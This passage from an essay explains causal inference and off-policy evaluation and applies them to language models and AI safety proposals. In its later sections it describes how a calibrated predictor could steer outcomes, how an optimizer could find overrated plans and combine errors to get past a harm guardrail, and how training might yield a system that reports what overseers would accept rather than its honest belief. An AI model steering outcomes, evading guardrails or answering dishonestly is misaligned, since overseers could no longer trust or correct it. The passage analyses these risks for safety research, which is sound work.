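When doctors chose the treatment, 80.3 percent of treatments succeeded. If a hospital switched everyone to the treatment with the higher recorded success rate, it would expect 83 percent to succeed, but only 78 percent would.

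With only 700 patients, the adjusted difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of about 3.4, so it could be due to chance. More patients would reduce that uncertainty, but even with a million, the model that uses only treatment would still predict 78 and 83 percent, just more precisely.

Adding stone size to the model fixes this mistake if stone size is the only confounder. Bottou and colleagues see unknown confounders as the real problem. Deciding what to adjust for requires some account of how the data came about.

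### Replacing an equation

A *structural causal model* provides that account. It has an equation for each variable in the model, and a probability distribution over background variables that stand for everything left out. For the kidney stones, the equations are

Z ← f₁(U₁) (stone size)

X ← f₂(Z, U₂) (treatment)

Y ← f₃(X, Z, U₃) (outcome)

The background variable U₂ might include a doctor's habits, and U₃ a patient's general health. The arrow ← means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we can't rearrange the equation as we could in algebra. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences gives a *causal graph*, here Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one. We also assume here that U₁, U₂ and U₃ are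 independent, so nothing outside the model affects both treatment and outcome.

The intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with X ← x and keeps the other equations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat each equation as a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Adopting a new policy is also an intervention, but the new equation is a rule instead of a constant.

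We can now derive the calculation for the kidney stones. Among patients who happened to receive treatment x, the chance of outcome y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x), summed over stone sizes z

Once we set the treatment from outside, it no longer depends on stone size, so P(z | x) becomes P(z). The equations for stone size and outcome haven't changed, so P(z) and P(y | x, z) keep their old values. This gives the *back-door adjustment formula*:

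P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. Small stones made up 25 percent of the surgery group and 77 percent of the other group, but 51 percent of all patients. The same reasoning covers a policy that chooses the treatment by stone size. Reserving surgery for large stones, for example, would succeed 80.0 percent of the time. (Importance weighting reaches the same answers by reweighting individual records.)

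The name comes from *back-door paths*, which connect the action to the outcome and begin with an arrow pointing into the action, such as X ← Z → Y. The formula is valid if the action affects none of the variables we adjust for and those variables block every back-door path. Adjusting for everything in the records can therefore be a mistake. If surgery does some of its harm through blood loss, comparing only patients who lost the same amount of blood would hide that harm.

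### What would have happened to one patient

A full set of equations can also answer counterfactual questions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an artificial clinic in which age, U, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 1 to patients younger than 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. In one version of the example, the equations are

X ← 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise 0

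where Y = 1 means recovery. Patients younger than 0.4 recover on treatment 0, and patients younger than 0.3 recover on treatment 1. Suppose that a patient of unknown age received treatment 1 and didn't recover. We can work out the chance that treatment 0 would have succeeded in three steps.

1. Infer the background conditions. The patient received treatment 1, so U is below 0.8. The treatment failed, so U is at least 0.3. Every age in between is equally likely.
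2. Change the equation. Replace the doctors' rule with X ← 0.
3. Recompute the outcome. The patient now recovers if U is below 0.4. That covers 0.1 of a range 0.5 wide, so the chance is 20 percent.

A new patient would have a 40 percent chance on the same treatment. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) explains the difference. A prospective question concerns new people, so we draw their background conditions afresh, while a retrospective question concerns someone in the records, so we keep what the record implies about them. A company deciding whether to release a language model needs a prospective answer, but it needs a retrospective one to learn whether a different reply would have prevented harm to a particular user.

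Answering a retrospective question requires much more from the model. In this clinic, any answer from 20 to 80 percent would be consistent with the observed outcomes combined with a perfect randomized trial of both treatments. The model gives 20 percent because its equation for recovery implies that anyone who recovers on treatment 1 would also have recovered on treatment 0. The three steps produce a precise number even if that implication is false.

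### Identifiability

A causal quantity is *identifiable* under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data give the same value for that quantity. Otherwise, no amount of that data will determine it.

In the kidney-stone model the effect of treatment is identifiable. Doctors used both treatments on stones of each size, so we can calculate every quantity in the adjustment formula from the records. In the clinic the effect isn't identifiable, even if the records include every patient's age. Nobody younger than 0.8 received treatment 0, so we can't tell from the records how well it works for them. Treatment 0 is better overall, and would cure 40 percent of all patients, while treatment 1 would cure 30 percent. But if privacy rules hide the ages, the records also become misleading, because nobody on treatment 0 recovered, compared with 37.5 percent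 of those on treatment 1. Doctors gave treatment 0 only to patients too old for either treatment to help.

In a hypothetical second clinic, treatment 0 never works and treatment 1 works for 37.5 percent of patients at every age. If its doctors follow the same rule, its records will look exactly like the first clinic's. A predictor trained on either clinic's records would be equally accurate and would favor treatment 1 in both.

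Treating such records as experimental results can be worse than having no records. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated an algorithm that learns by trial and error which treatment works better in the first clinic. It did much worse when it started with 5,000 of the clinic's records than when it started with none. With the records, it remained biased towards the wrong treatment until near the end of the 10,000 rounds.

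Identification is sometimes possible even when the confounder is hidden. Suppose a treatment affects the outcome only by changing the level of some substance W in the blood, and the hidden confounder influences treatment and outcome but not W. Nothing confounds the effect of X on W, so P(w | x) measures it directly. The only back-door path from W to Y runs through X, so adjusting for X gives the effect of W on Y. Putting the two steps together gives the *front-door formula*:

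P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(w | x) · [Σ P(y | w, x′) · P(x′)], summed over w outside the brackets and x′ inside them

For more complicated graphs, we can use the *do-calculus*, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. The rules specify when a graph allows us to drop an observation from an expression, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action. If no sequence of these steps removes every do from P(y | do(x)), the effect isn't identifiable without further assumptions, such as linear equations. Efficient algorithms can check this before anyone collects data.

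### Which equations survive a change of policy

A simple causal model of a chatbot has one equation for the user's prompt, another for the response and a third for the rating. Replacing the language model changes the response equation. A new group of users changes the prompt equation, and new instructions to labelers change the rating equation. All three appear in the data as distribution shift, but they require different remedies. If only the response equation has changed, the rating equation still holds, and the developers can keep using what they have learned about how ratings depend on prompts and responses.

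The graph can imply that people will rate by the same rule as before, but it doesn't determine what ratings that rule gives to responses nobody has rated. Developers still need overlap, or some reason to trust the reward model's extrapolation. Researchers have tried to supply such reasons by building causal assumptions into reward models.

Some apparent changes in how the world works can be explained by a fixed mechanism once the model includes the missing causal arrow. In the earlier police example, each new forecast changed the distribution of the data, but the equation linking forecasts to recorded offenses stayed the same. An analyst who knew that equation could have calculated where the forecasts would settle without any retraining.

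*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* applies this idea to an agent that acts over many steps and sees only part of its environment. In one example, a delivery rover is trained in a city with mild weather, then moved somewhere with different friction and visibility. The model has a separate term for how each part of the environment changes from one step to the next. If engineers know what is different in the new location, they can replace the affected terms, keep the others, and recompute how well the rover's policy will do.

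Finding out what changed can be harder. Suppose someone tampers with a fair coin so that it lands heads 75 percent of the time. A device that turns half of the tails into heads would have that effect, and so would one that turns every tail into a head and half of the original heads into tails. If we attached each device to a coin that naturally lands heads 90 percent of the time, the first would give 95 percent heads and the second 55 percent.

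### Transporting results to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect *transportable* if we can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old one and passive observation of the new one. Their method starts from a causal graph that both populations share and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. If every variable is marked, nothing transfers from the old population to the new one. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains that leaving a variable unmarked means assuming its mechanism is the same in both populations.

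If a second hospital resembles the first except that 80 percent of its patients have large stones, only stone size gets a mark. The success rates for each stone size carry over, and weighting them by the second hospital's mix of stone sizes gives a predicted success rate of 77 percent for surgery and 72 percent for the alternative. If the surgeons might also differ in skill, the outcome gets a mark too and the old rates no longer apply. The second hospital could estimate new rates from its own records, but if its doctors choose treatments using information they don't record, it can't do so and the effect is not transportable.

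The correct adjustment depends on the causal graph as well as the data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares three ways in which two populations can differ. If their ages differ, we should reweight the experimental results by age. If their ages are the same but a recorded score reflects age differently in each, the scores will differ but the treatment effect will not, so reweighting by score would introduce an error. If the treatment changes the score differently in the new population, the weights must come from how the score responds to treatment in that population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for determining, from any causal graph that marks where the populations differ, whether a result transfers and, if so, which formula to use.

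### The graph is an assumption

The main objection to causal models is that somebody has to supply the graph, and the data often can't show whether it is right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that causal assumptions don't follow from non-experimental data. Bareinboim and colleagues call the usual assumption, that there are no unmeasured confounders, opaque and untestable in practice. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* gives an example where a single arrow decides whether an effect is transportable, so a small mistake in the graph can matter a great deal. The objection is especially serious for language models. Doctors can defend the claim that kidney stone size influences both treatment and outcome, but it is much harder to list everything that influences whether a user likes a long conversation.

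One response is that researchers who avoid graphs still make the assumptions. A hospital that switches treatments because 83 is more than 78 is assuming there is no confounding, whether or not it draws a diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest that researchers prefer to "make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract more criticism. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

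Randomization does more, because it makes one of the assumptions true. If a coin flip decides the treatment, it replaces the doctors' equation, and no confounder can influence the choice, even one nobody has thought of. Bareinboim and colleagues extend this to any policy that the investigators run themselves using only recorded information. Investigators can use data collected under such a policy to evaluate other policies without assuming that there are no hidden confounders.

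Logs from a language model can meet this condition. The model samples each response using only its input and random numbers, so if the company keeps the full input, hidden facts about the user can affect the response only through what was recorded. This protects comparisons between whole responses from confounding by those facts. It doesn't isolate the effect of one feature, such as citations, because responses with citations may also be longer or more careful.

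Experiments are often expensive or slow. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median cost of $41,117 per patient in trials of drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016, and Bottou and colleagues report that a typical experiment on an advertising system like Bing's takes a couple of months. Parbhoo and colleagues find causal models useful even when an effect isn't identifiable, because the analysis shows which experiment would supply the missing information.

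Even without an experiment, existing records can sometimes limit the range of possible success rates. In the clinic with hidden ages, 80 percent of patients never received treatment 0. Anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered on it, so its true success rate is between 0 and 80 percent. The same reasoning puts treatment 1 between 30 and 50 percent. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which treatment is better, but they can speed up an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a trial-and-error algorithm that uses such bounds outperforms one that ignores the records.

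Narrower limits require a judgment about how strong the hidden confounding could be. Suppose that, among patients with kidney stones of the same size, doctors chose healthier people for surgery, and that these people would have a success rate δ points higher than the others under either treatment. Half of the patients received each treatment, so correcting for this lowers the estimate for surgery by δ/2 and raises the estimate for the other treatment by the same amount. Surgery loses its lead if δ is more than 5.4 points. A doctor may be able to judge whether a gap that large is plausible, which is easier than judging whether there is any hidden confounding.

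Some graphs also have testable implications. If X affects Y only through W, and Z is their only common cause, then X and Y must be independent among cases with the same W and Z, and data that show otherwise are evidence against the graph. But the kidney-stone graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence and fits any table of counts. A graph that passes its tests can still be wrong. Both X → Z → Y and X ← Z → Y imply that X and Y are independent once we know Z, and no amount of passive data can distinguish them, even though changing X can change Y only in the first graph.

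## Theory: can a good enough predictor do without an explicit causal model?

If data often can't show whether a causal graph is right, one option is to drop the graph and train a better predictor. Pearl objects that a system that only optimizes some property of its data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated the objective. Yet language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, can answer questions about interventions and use tools to act on the world. Some of their training data may be richer than Pearl's argument assumes, or a predictor that does well in enough situations may have learned a causal model without anyone writing one down.

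### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and in each round only one of them pays out. A light shows an expert which one it is, so the expert always presses the right button and wins. Someone records the presses and the results, but not the light, and trains a model to predict the records. The model learns that the expert presses each button half the time and that every press wins.

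These predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model plays the game itself by sampling each press from its own predictions, it presses a button at random, because it can't see the light. It then predicts a win with 100 percent probability, because pressing that button always came with a win in the records, but it wins only 50 percent of the time.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyze an equivalent game with two boxes and call the mistake a self-delusion. The expert's press was evidence about the light because the light caused it. The model's own press has no such cause. If θ is the button that pays and a is the press, Bayes' rule gives

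P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)

The expert never pressed the wrong button, so P(a | θ) is zero unless a = θ, and the model becomes certain that it has pressed the right one. The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, do(a), which removes the factor P(a | θ). The press then leaves the probabilities for the light at one half each, and

P(win | do(a)) = Σ P(win | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½

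The model can still learn from the result. If it presses the left button and loses, it should infer that the right button was the winning one.

The mistake can compound over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert being imitated picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the imitator picks arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by 3. But if the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies those odds by 6, so they double despite the loss. In two of three sample runs, this imitator settled on a wrong arm, once choosing the same one in 19 of 20 rounds. In all three runs where the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it mostly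 chose the best arm by the end.

A chatbot's earlier replies sit in its context next to the user's messages. A well-informed person's statement that cheeseburgers are on the menu is evidence about the menu, but the chatbot's own guess is not. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect of confusing the two to be small when the user's messages already reveal most of the hidden information, and large when the messages are ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more.

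The repair depends on knowing the causal structure. On a second machine, pressing a button could make it the one that pays. That machine's records would look the same as the first's, but a random press would win every time.

One way to train the model correctly is to let it choose its own action, ask the expert what they would have done at that point, and train on the expert's answer. This requires the expert to be available during training. Ortega and colleagues argue that a fixed set of recordings isn't enough in general, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, unless the developers add assumptions about what the expert could see. Reinforcement learning instead avoids the mistake by treating actions as choices made from outside the model.

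### What doing well under many shifts implies

The button model fails because it lacks one causal fact. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned such facts if it does well under enough different conditions.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment then changes through interventions that fix a variable or transform its value, or through random mixtures of these. The agent is told what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. If it chooses an optimal policy for every such shift, those policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If its regret (its shortfall from the best achievable payoff) never exceeds a small amount δ, the policies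 determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though weak causal links may be missing.

The proof works by finding the points where the agent changes its decision. As an invented example, suppose an agent predicts whether a lawn is wet and scores one point for being right. We want to know q, the probability that turning on the sprinkler makes the lawn wet. We tell the agent that with probability p someone has turned the sprinkler on, and that otherwise someone has covered the lawn to keep it dry. The lawn is then wet with probability pq, so the best prediction is "wet" whenever pq is above one half. If an optimal agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when p reaches 0.625, q must be 0.8. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, the same switch shows only that q is between 0.76 and 0.84.

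The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it never observes. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the result can fail for a few finely tuned environments. The decision can't affect the payoff by changing the environment, which rules out a chatbot whose answers change what the user wants. Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this last restriction. They also expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to learn less complete causal knowledge.

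The theorem concerns the information in a policy and doesn't require a neural network to store anything that looks like a graph. A predictor can therefore be robust without an explicit causal model, but not without the information that such a model would contain. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will supply this information. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, so it can't generalize robustly either. For the two button machines, some information has to come from outside the passive records.

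### Learning from records of experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can get this information by experimenting, and can learn how to experiment from records of others' experiments. Each episode used a small world of five variables with new causal links. An expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what it affected. The expert then received a goal, such as making variable E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. An agent learned to imitate the expert's actions from a fixed dataset.

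In the training data, variable D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D. The agent experimented, found the new link and used it to earn rewards close to the best possible. Its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had previously produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, including when it had never seen that combination in training.

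This is compatible with the result from Ortega and colleagues because the experts in the two cases know different things. The button expert acts on a light that the imitator can't see, whereas Lampinen's expert acts on the results of experiments, which appear in the records and which the imitator can run itself. If the button expert had no light and instead tried both buttons in a practice round before pressing the one that worked, an imitator could copy the whole procedure and win.

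Lampinen's result is also consistent with Richens and Everitt's. Their agent has to do well immediately after a shift, so it needs the causal information in advance. Lampinen's agent can collect the information when it arrives in a new world. Follow-up tests showed that it had to intervene at that stage, not just observe.

Lampinen and colleagues object to the assumption that passive data must be observational. The results in a scientific paper remain experimental when somebody else reads them, and language models are trained on many descriptions of experiments, repairs and debugging. Pearl's limit still applies to data that contain only associations, but a large collection of human writing also records interventions and their results.

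Written explanations can also supply causal information that the examples lack. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the features no longer occurred together. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could extend an experimental strategy to a feature that was never relevant in its four worked examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

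These results come from small worlds with few possible experiments. They show that passive training can produce a useful strategy for intervening, but not how often it does so when a system faces hidden causes it can't test. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust strategies.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed current proposal for a predictive approach to safety. RLHF rewards a model's answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Bengio and colleagues worry that this, along with imitating human text, can produce goals that no developer specified. Their design, Scientist AI, would train a predictor to answer questions honestly without rewarding it for the effects of its answers.

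The training data would distinguish facts from claims. "The instrument recorded 20 degrees" is a fact, while most text would appear as "this person wrote that X". The predictor would then estimate the probability that X is true separately from whether people say it. The ideal answer to any question is a Bayesian posterior, written P_n(y | x). It starts from a broad prior over possible explanations of the world and gives more weight to those that fit a fixed dataset of n observations.

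The explanations in this prior are structural causal models, and the predictor must be able to answer questions about interventions, including the effects of releasing its own answers. The proposal therefore relies on causal information, even though the trained network need not contain an explicit graph. It also uses the repair for the button problem, because it treats a released answer as an intervention.

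An accurate predictor could still steer events. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance of moving right equals the published prediction if that prediction is between 25 and 75 percent, so any prediction in this range is correct. A predictor that published 75 percent when the marker was to the left of position 10, and 25 percent when it was to the right, would be perfectly calibrated and keep the marker near 10. This is a case of performative prediction in which accuracy alone does not determine the outcome.

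*Consequence-invariance* is meant to stop training from favoring such a predictor. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the consequences of its answers, but they may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of those consequences. Formally, training is consequence-invariant if the probability of moving from one predictor to another stays the same under any relabeling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged.

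In the marker example, left and right are equally likely under the prior, so swapping them is a relabeling of this kind. If a predictor respects this symmetry and publishes 75 percent at position 5, it must publish 25 percent at position −5. The predictor that steers towards 10 breaks the symmetry because it publishes 75 percent at both positions. But a predictor that steers towards 0 respects it, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They impose the symmetry requirement on training because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make some asymmetric errors.

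### The safety bound

The design also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than an allowed amount, as judged by the ideal posterior. The main theorem is

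P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss, and some share of each group is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

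Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot would cause such harm only if its guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw, such as trusting a reassuring tone, caused all the errors, the share could be as high as one in a hundred.

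They expect C to be moderate because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The proof only averages over the levels of loss, so the safety case depends on C and R. Nobody can compute either directly. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The paper also acknowledges several limits. It describes requirements for a system but doesn't supply a finished method for separating facts from claims. The theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse, or several predictors interacting. It measures harm by the posterior, so a hazard may go undetected if the data contain too little about it. Even a perfect predictor would require the further assumption that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

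Training may also fail to produce honest answers about things that developers can't check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that learns to answer questions about weather reports. Its developers can check answers about temperature but have no record of sunshine. An honest system, which reports its own best estimate, can give the same answers throughout training as one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that training only on feedback about behavior can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI.

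Bengio and colleagues claim only to reduce this problem. They argue that the true state of the world usually explains many people's statements more compactly than separate accounts of what each person would say, so training should favor that explanation. This argument gives a reason to expect honest answers, but it does not provide the guarantee that Friedl and colleagues rule out.

### Searching over the predictor's answers

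Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face in deployment. They accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be badly overconfident on rare questions. If another system proposes plans and an optimizer picks the one with the best prediction, the optimizer is likely to find those questions, for the same reason that it finds the responses a reward model overrates.

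This is best-of-n sampling again, so choosing from n plans makes any given plan at most n times as likely as before. If a share ε of the proposed plans have badly wrong predictions, the chosen plan has one with probability at most nε. When ε is one in 10,000, this bound is 1 percent for 100 plans, but for 10,000 plans it is 100 percent and gives no protection. The actual probability for 10,000 plans is about 63 percent if the wrong predictions always look better than the right ones.

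More training can reduce ε, so the predictor can remain accurate under any fixed amount of search. It may not remain accurate if the optimizer searches harder as the predictor improves. Developers could count the optimizer's queries among the predictor's deployment queries, but they would then need evidence that the predictor is accurate on those queries, which would change whenever the predictor changed.

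An exact posterior wouldn't have this problem. If its prior were right, its predictions would be correct on average even for the plan that looked best, like the scores corrected by Bayes' rule in the best-of-100 example. The problem arises because the trained predictor still differs from the posterior, and the optimizer favors plans that the predictor overrates as a result.

Search also undermines the argument that R is small, because that argument assumes that errors rarely fit together by chance. An optimizer that tries many plans and keeps the ones that pass the guardrail can combine unrelated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor from their guarantee. But they also suggest using the predictor as a guardrail for such agents, so the guarantee leaves a gap in one of the main uses they have in mind.

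### Predicting an agent from its behavior

Developers who can't inspect an agent's causal model might hope to predict its future behaviour from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out the limits of such predictions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff according to an internal causal model, and that this model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the agent was observed.

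In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40 percent of patients have healthy blood pressure without help. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients, and treatment 0 cures half of them. The system then moves to a group of patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. We want to know which treatment it will choose.

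For the 40 percent whose blood pressure was already healthy, the second drug changes nothing, so the old results still apply. For the other 60 percent, the records don't show what would happen if their blood pressure were healthy, and the system's internal model could contain any answer. In the worst case for treatment 1, it would cure none of them and treatment 0 would cure them all. Treatment 1 would then cure 40 percent of all patients and treatment 0 would cure 80 percent. In the best case for treatment 1, the rates would be 100 and 20 percent. In general, the smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have in the system's model is

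P₁(healthy pressure, recovered) + P₀(healthy pressure, not recovered) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of patients in the original environment under treatments 1 and 0. Here this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the result were positive. With the same cure rates, that would require more than two-thirds of the patients to have healthy blood pressure without help.

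Bellot and colleagues prove that this limit is exact. Whenever it fails to rule out a decision, some internal model consistent with everything observed would lead the system to choose that decision, so no analysis of the same behavior could rule it out. Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about the original environment can be off by up to 10 percentage points in total, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the system pursues a proxy for recovery that is present in at least 90 percent of the cases where the patient recovers.

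Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range, provided its model is right about those environments too. Richens and Everitt's theorem describes the extreme case, in which good decisions under every shift reveal the whole model. At the other extreme, the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that we then can't rule out any decision from its past behavior.

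## Theory: estimating a new policy from old records

The developers of a language model can calculate the probability that it gives to any response, whereas an outside observer has to guess what an agent will do in a new situation. But the developers don't know how well those responses would turn out. They can use off-policy evaluation to try to estimate this from the outcomes of an earlier model's responses.

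Suppose each record contains a situation x, the action a that the logging policy π₀ took, and the outcome r that followed, such as a user's rating. Let q(x, a) be the average outcome of action a in situation x. The value of a target policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(x) · π(a | x) · q(x, a), summed over situations and actions

We know π, and the records show how often each situation arises. Estimating q is difficult because each record contains the outcome of only one action.

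### Four estimators

The *direct method* fits a model q̂ to the records and averages its predictions over the actions that π would take:

DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a)

One way to estimate the value of a new policy π is to fit a reward predictor q̂ to old records and average its predictions for the actions π takes. Judging a new language model by its average reward-model score is an example. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that developers usually fit q̂ without knowing π, so q̂ may be most accurate about actions that π rarely takes.

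*Inverse propensity scoring*, or IPS, uses the recorded outcomes themselves and corrects for how often each action appears. It multiplies each outcome by the importance weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ):

IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ

This is the same reweighting as in the bound on a reward model's error. In a given situation x, the average contribution of a record is

Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · q(x, a) = Σₐ π(a | x) · q(x, a)

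The logging probabilities cancel, and averaging over situations gives V(π). This requires no model of the outcomes.

The kidney-stone records make a good test, with "surgery for everyone" as the target policy. Doctors operated on 87 of the 357 patients with small stones and 263 of the 343 with large ones. A surgery patient with a small stone therefore has a weight of 357/87, or 4.1, and one with a large stone has a weight of 343/263, or 1.3. Patients who had the other treatment have a weight of zero. Surgery succeeded for 81 and 192 patients in the two groups, so

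IPS = [81 · (357/87) + 192 · (343/263)] / 700 = (332.4 + 250.4) / 700 = 83.3%

Causal adjustment gave the same figure because the two methods do the same arithmetic here, in a different order, since each surgery patient with a small stone represents 4.1 patients with small stones.

IPS can give impossible answers in small samples. Suppose a coin flip chose between two actions in 100 records, the target policy always takes the first action, and every outcome was a success. If the coin happened to choose the first action 56 times, each of those records has a weight of 2, and IPS estimates a success rate of 112 percent. The *self-normalized* form divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

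SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This gives 100 percent. The estimate is always a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so it stays within their range, and adding 10 points to every rating adds 10 to the estimate. But it has a small bias, which disappears as records accumulate. For the kidney stones it agrees exactly with IPS, because we calculated the logging probabilities from the same 700 patients and the weights add up to 700.

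The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct its mistakes:

DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose the weights use estimated logging probabilities π̂₀, and let k = π₀/π̂₀, which is 1 wherever the estimate is right. Provided that q̂ and π̂₀ come from other data, the average contribution of a record in situation x is

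Σₐ π · [q̂ + k · (q − q̂)] = Σₐ π · q + Σₐ π · (1 − k) · (q̂ − q)

The last sum is the bias, and each of its terms is a product of two errors, so the bias is zero if either the outcome model or the logging probabilities are right everywhere. The kidney stone example also shows this. An analyst who ignores stone size would predict a 78 percent success rate for surgery and estimate everyone's chance of surgery at 50 percent.

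| Outcome model uses stone size | Logging probabilities use stone size | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| No | Yes | 78.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Yes | No | 83.3% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| No | No | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

In practice, the estimated logging probabilities and the outcome model are usually both a little wrong. If k is within 10 percent of 1 and the outcome model is off by at most 0.1, the bias is at most 0.01. But if the true logging probability is five times the estimate, the bias is four times the outcome model's error, and the direct method alone would have been less biased.

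The doubly robust estimator also tends to vary less than IPS. Part of the variance of IPS arises because π₀ often takes a different action from π. When the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, this part is proportional to q² for IPS and to (q̂ − q)² for the doubly robust estimator, according to Dudík and colleagues' formulas. If ratings average 8 out of 10 and the outcome model is off by 1, this part is 64 times smaller for the doubly robust estimator. The part that comes from randomness in the ratings is the same for both.

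Dudík and colleagues tested this on nine classification datasets, where they could calculate the right answer. They treated each possible label as an action, revealed whether one randomly chosen label was correct, and hid the rest. They then estimated a trained classifier's error rate, repeating the exercise 500 times per dataset. The direct method was badly biased because its linear model couldn't capture the pattern of errors. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. But Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the outcome model is poor enough, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than both IPS and self-normalized IPS, and they construct alternatives that avoid this.

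### What the records have to satisfy

IPS needs the probabilities that the logging policy used. A company that runs the policy itself can record them, but Dudík and colleagues say that engineering constraints make perfect knowledge of them rare in web search and advertising. Many language model systems discard unlikely tokens (words or word fragments) before sampling. This raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so weights based on the original probabilities would be wrong.

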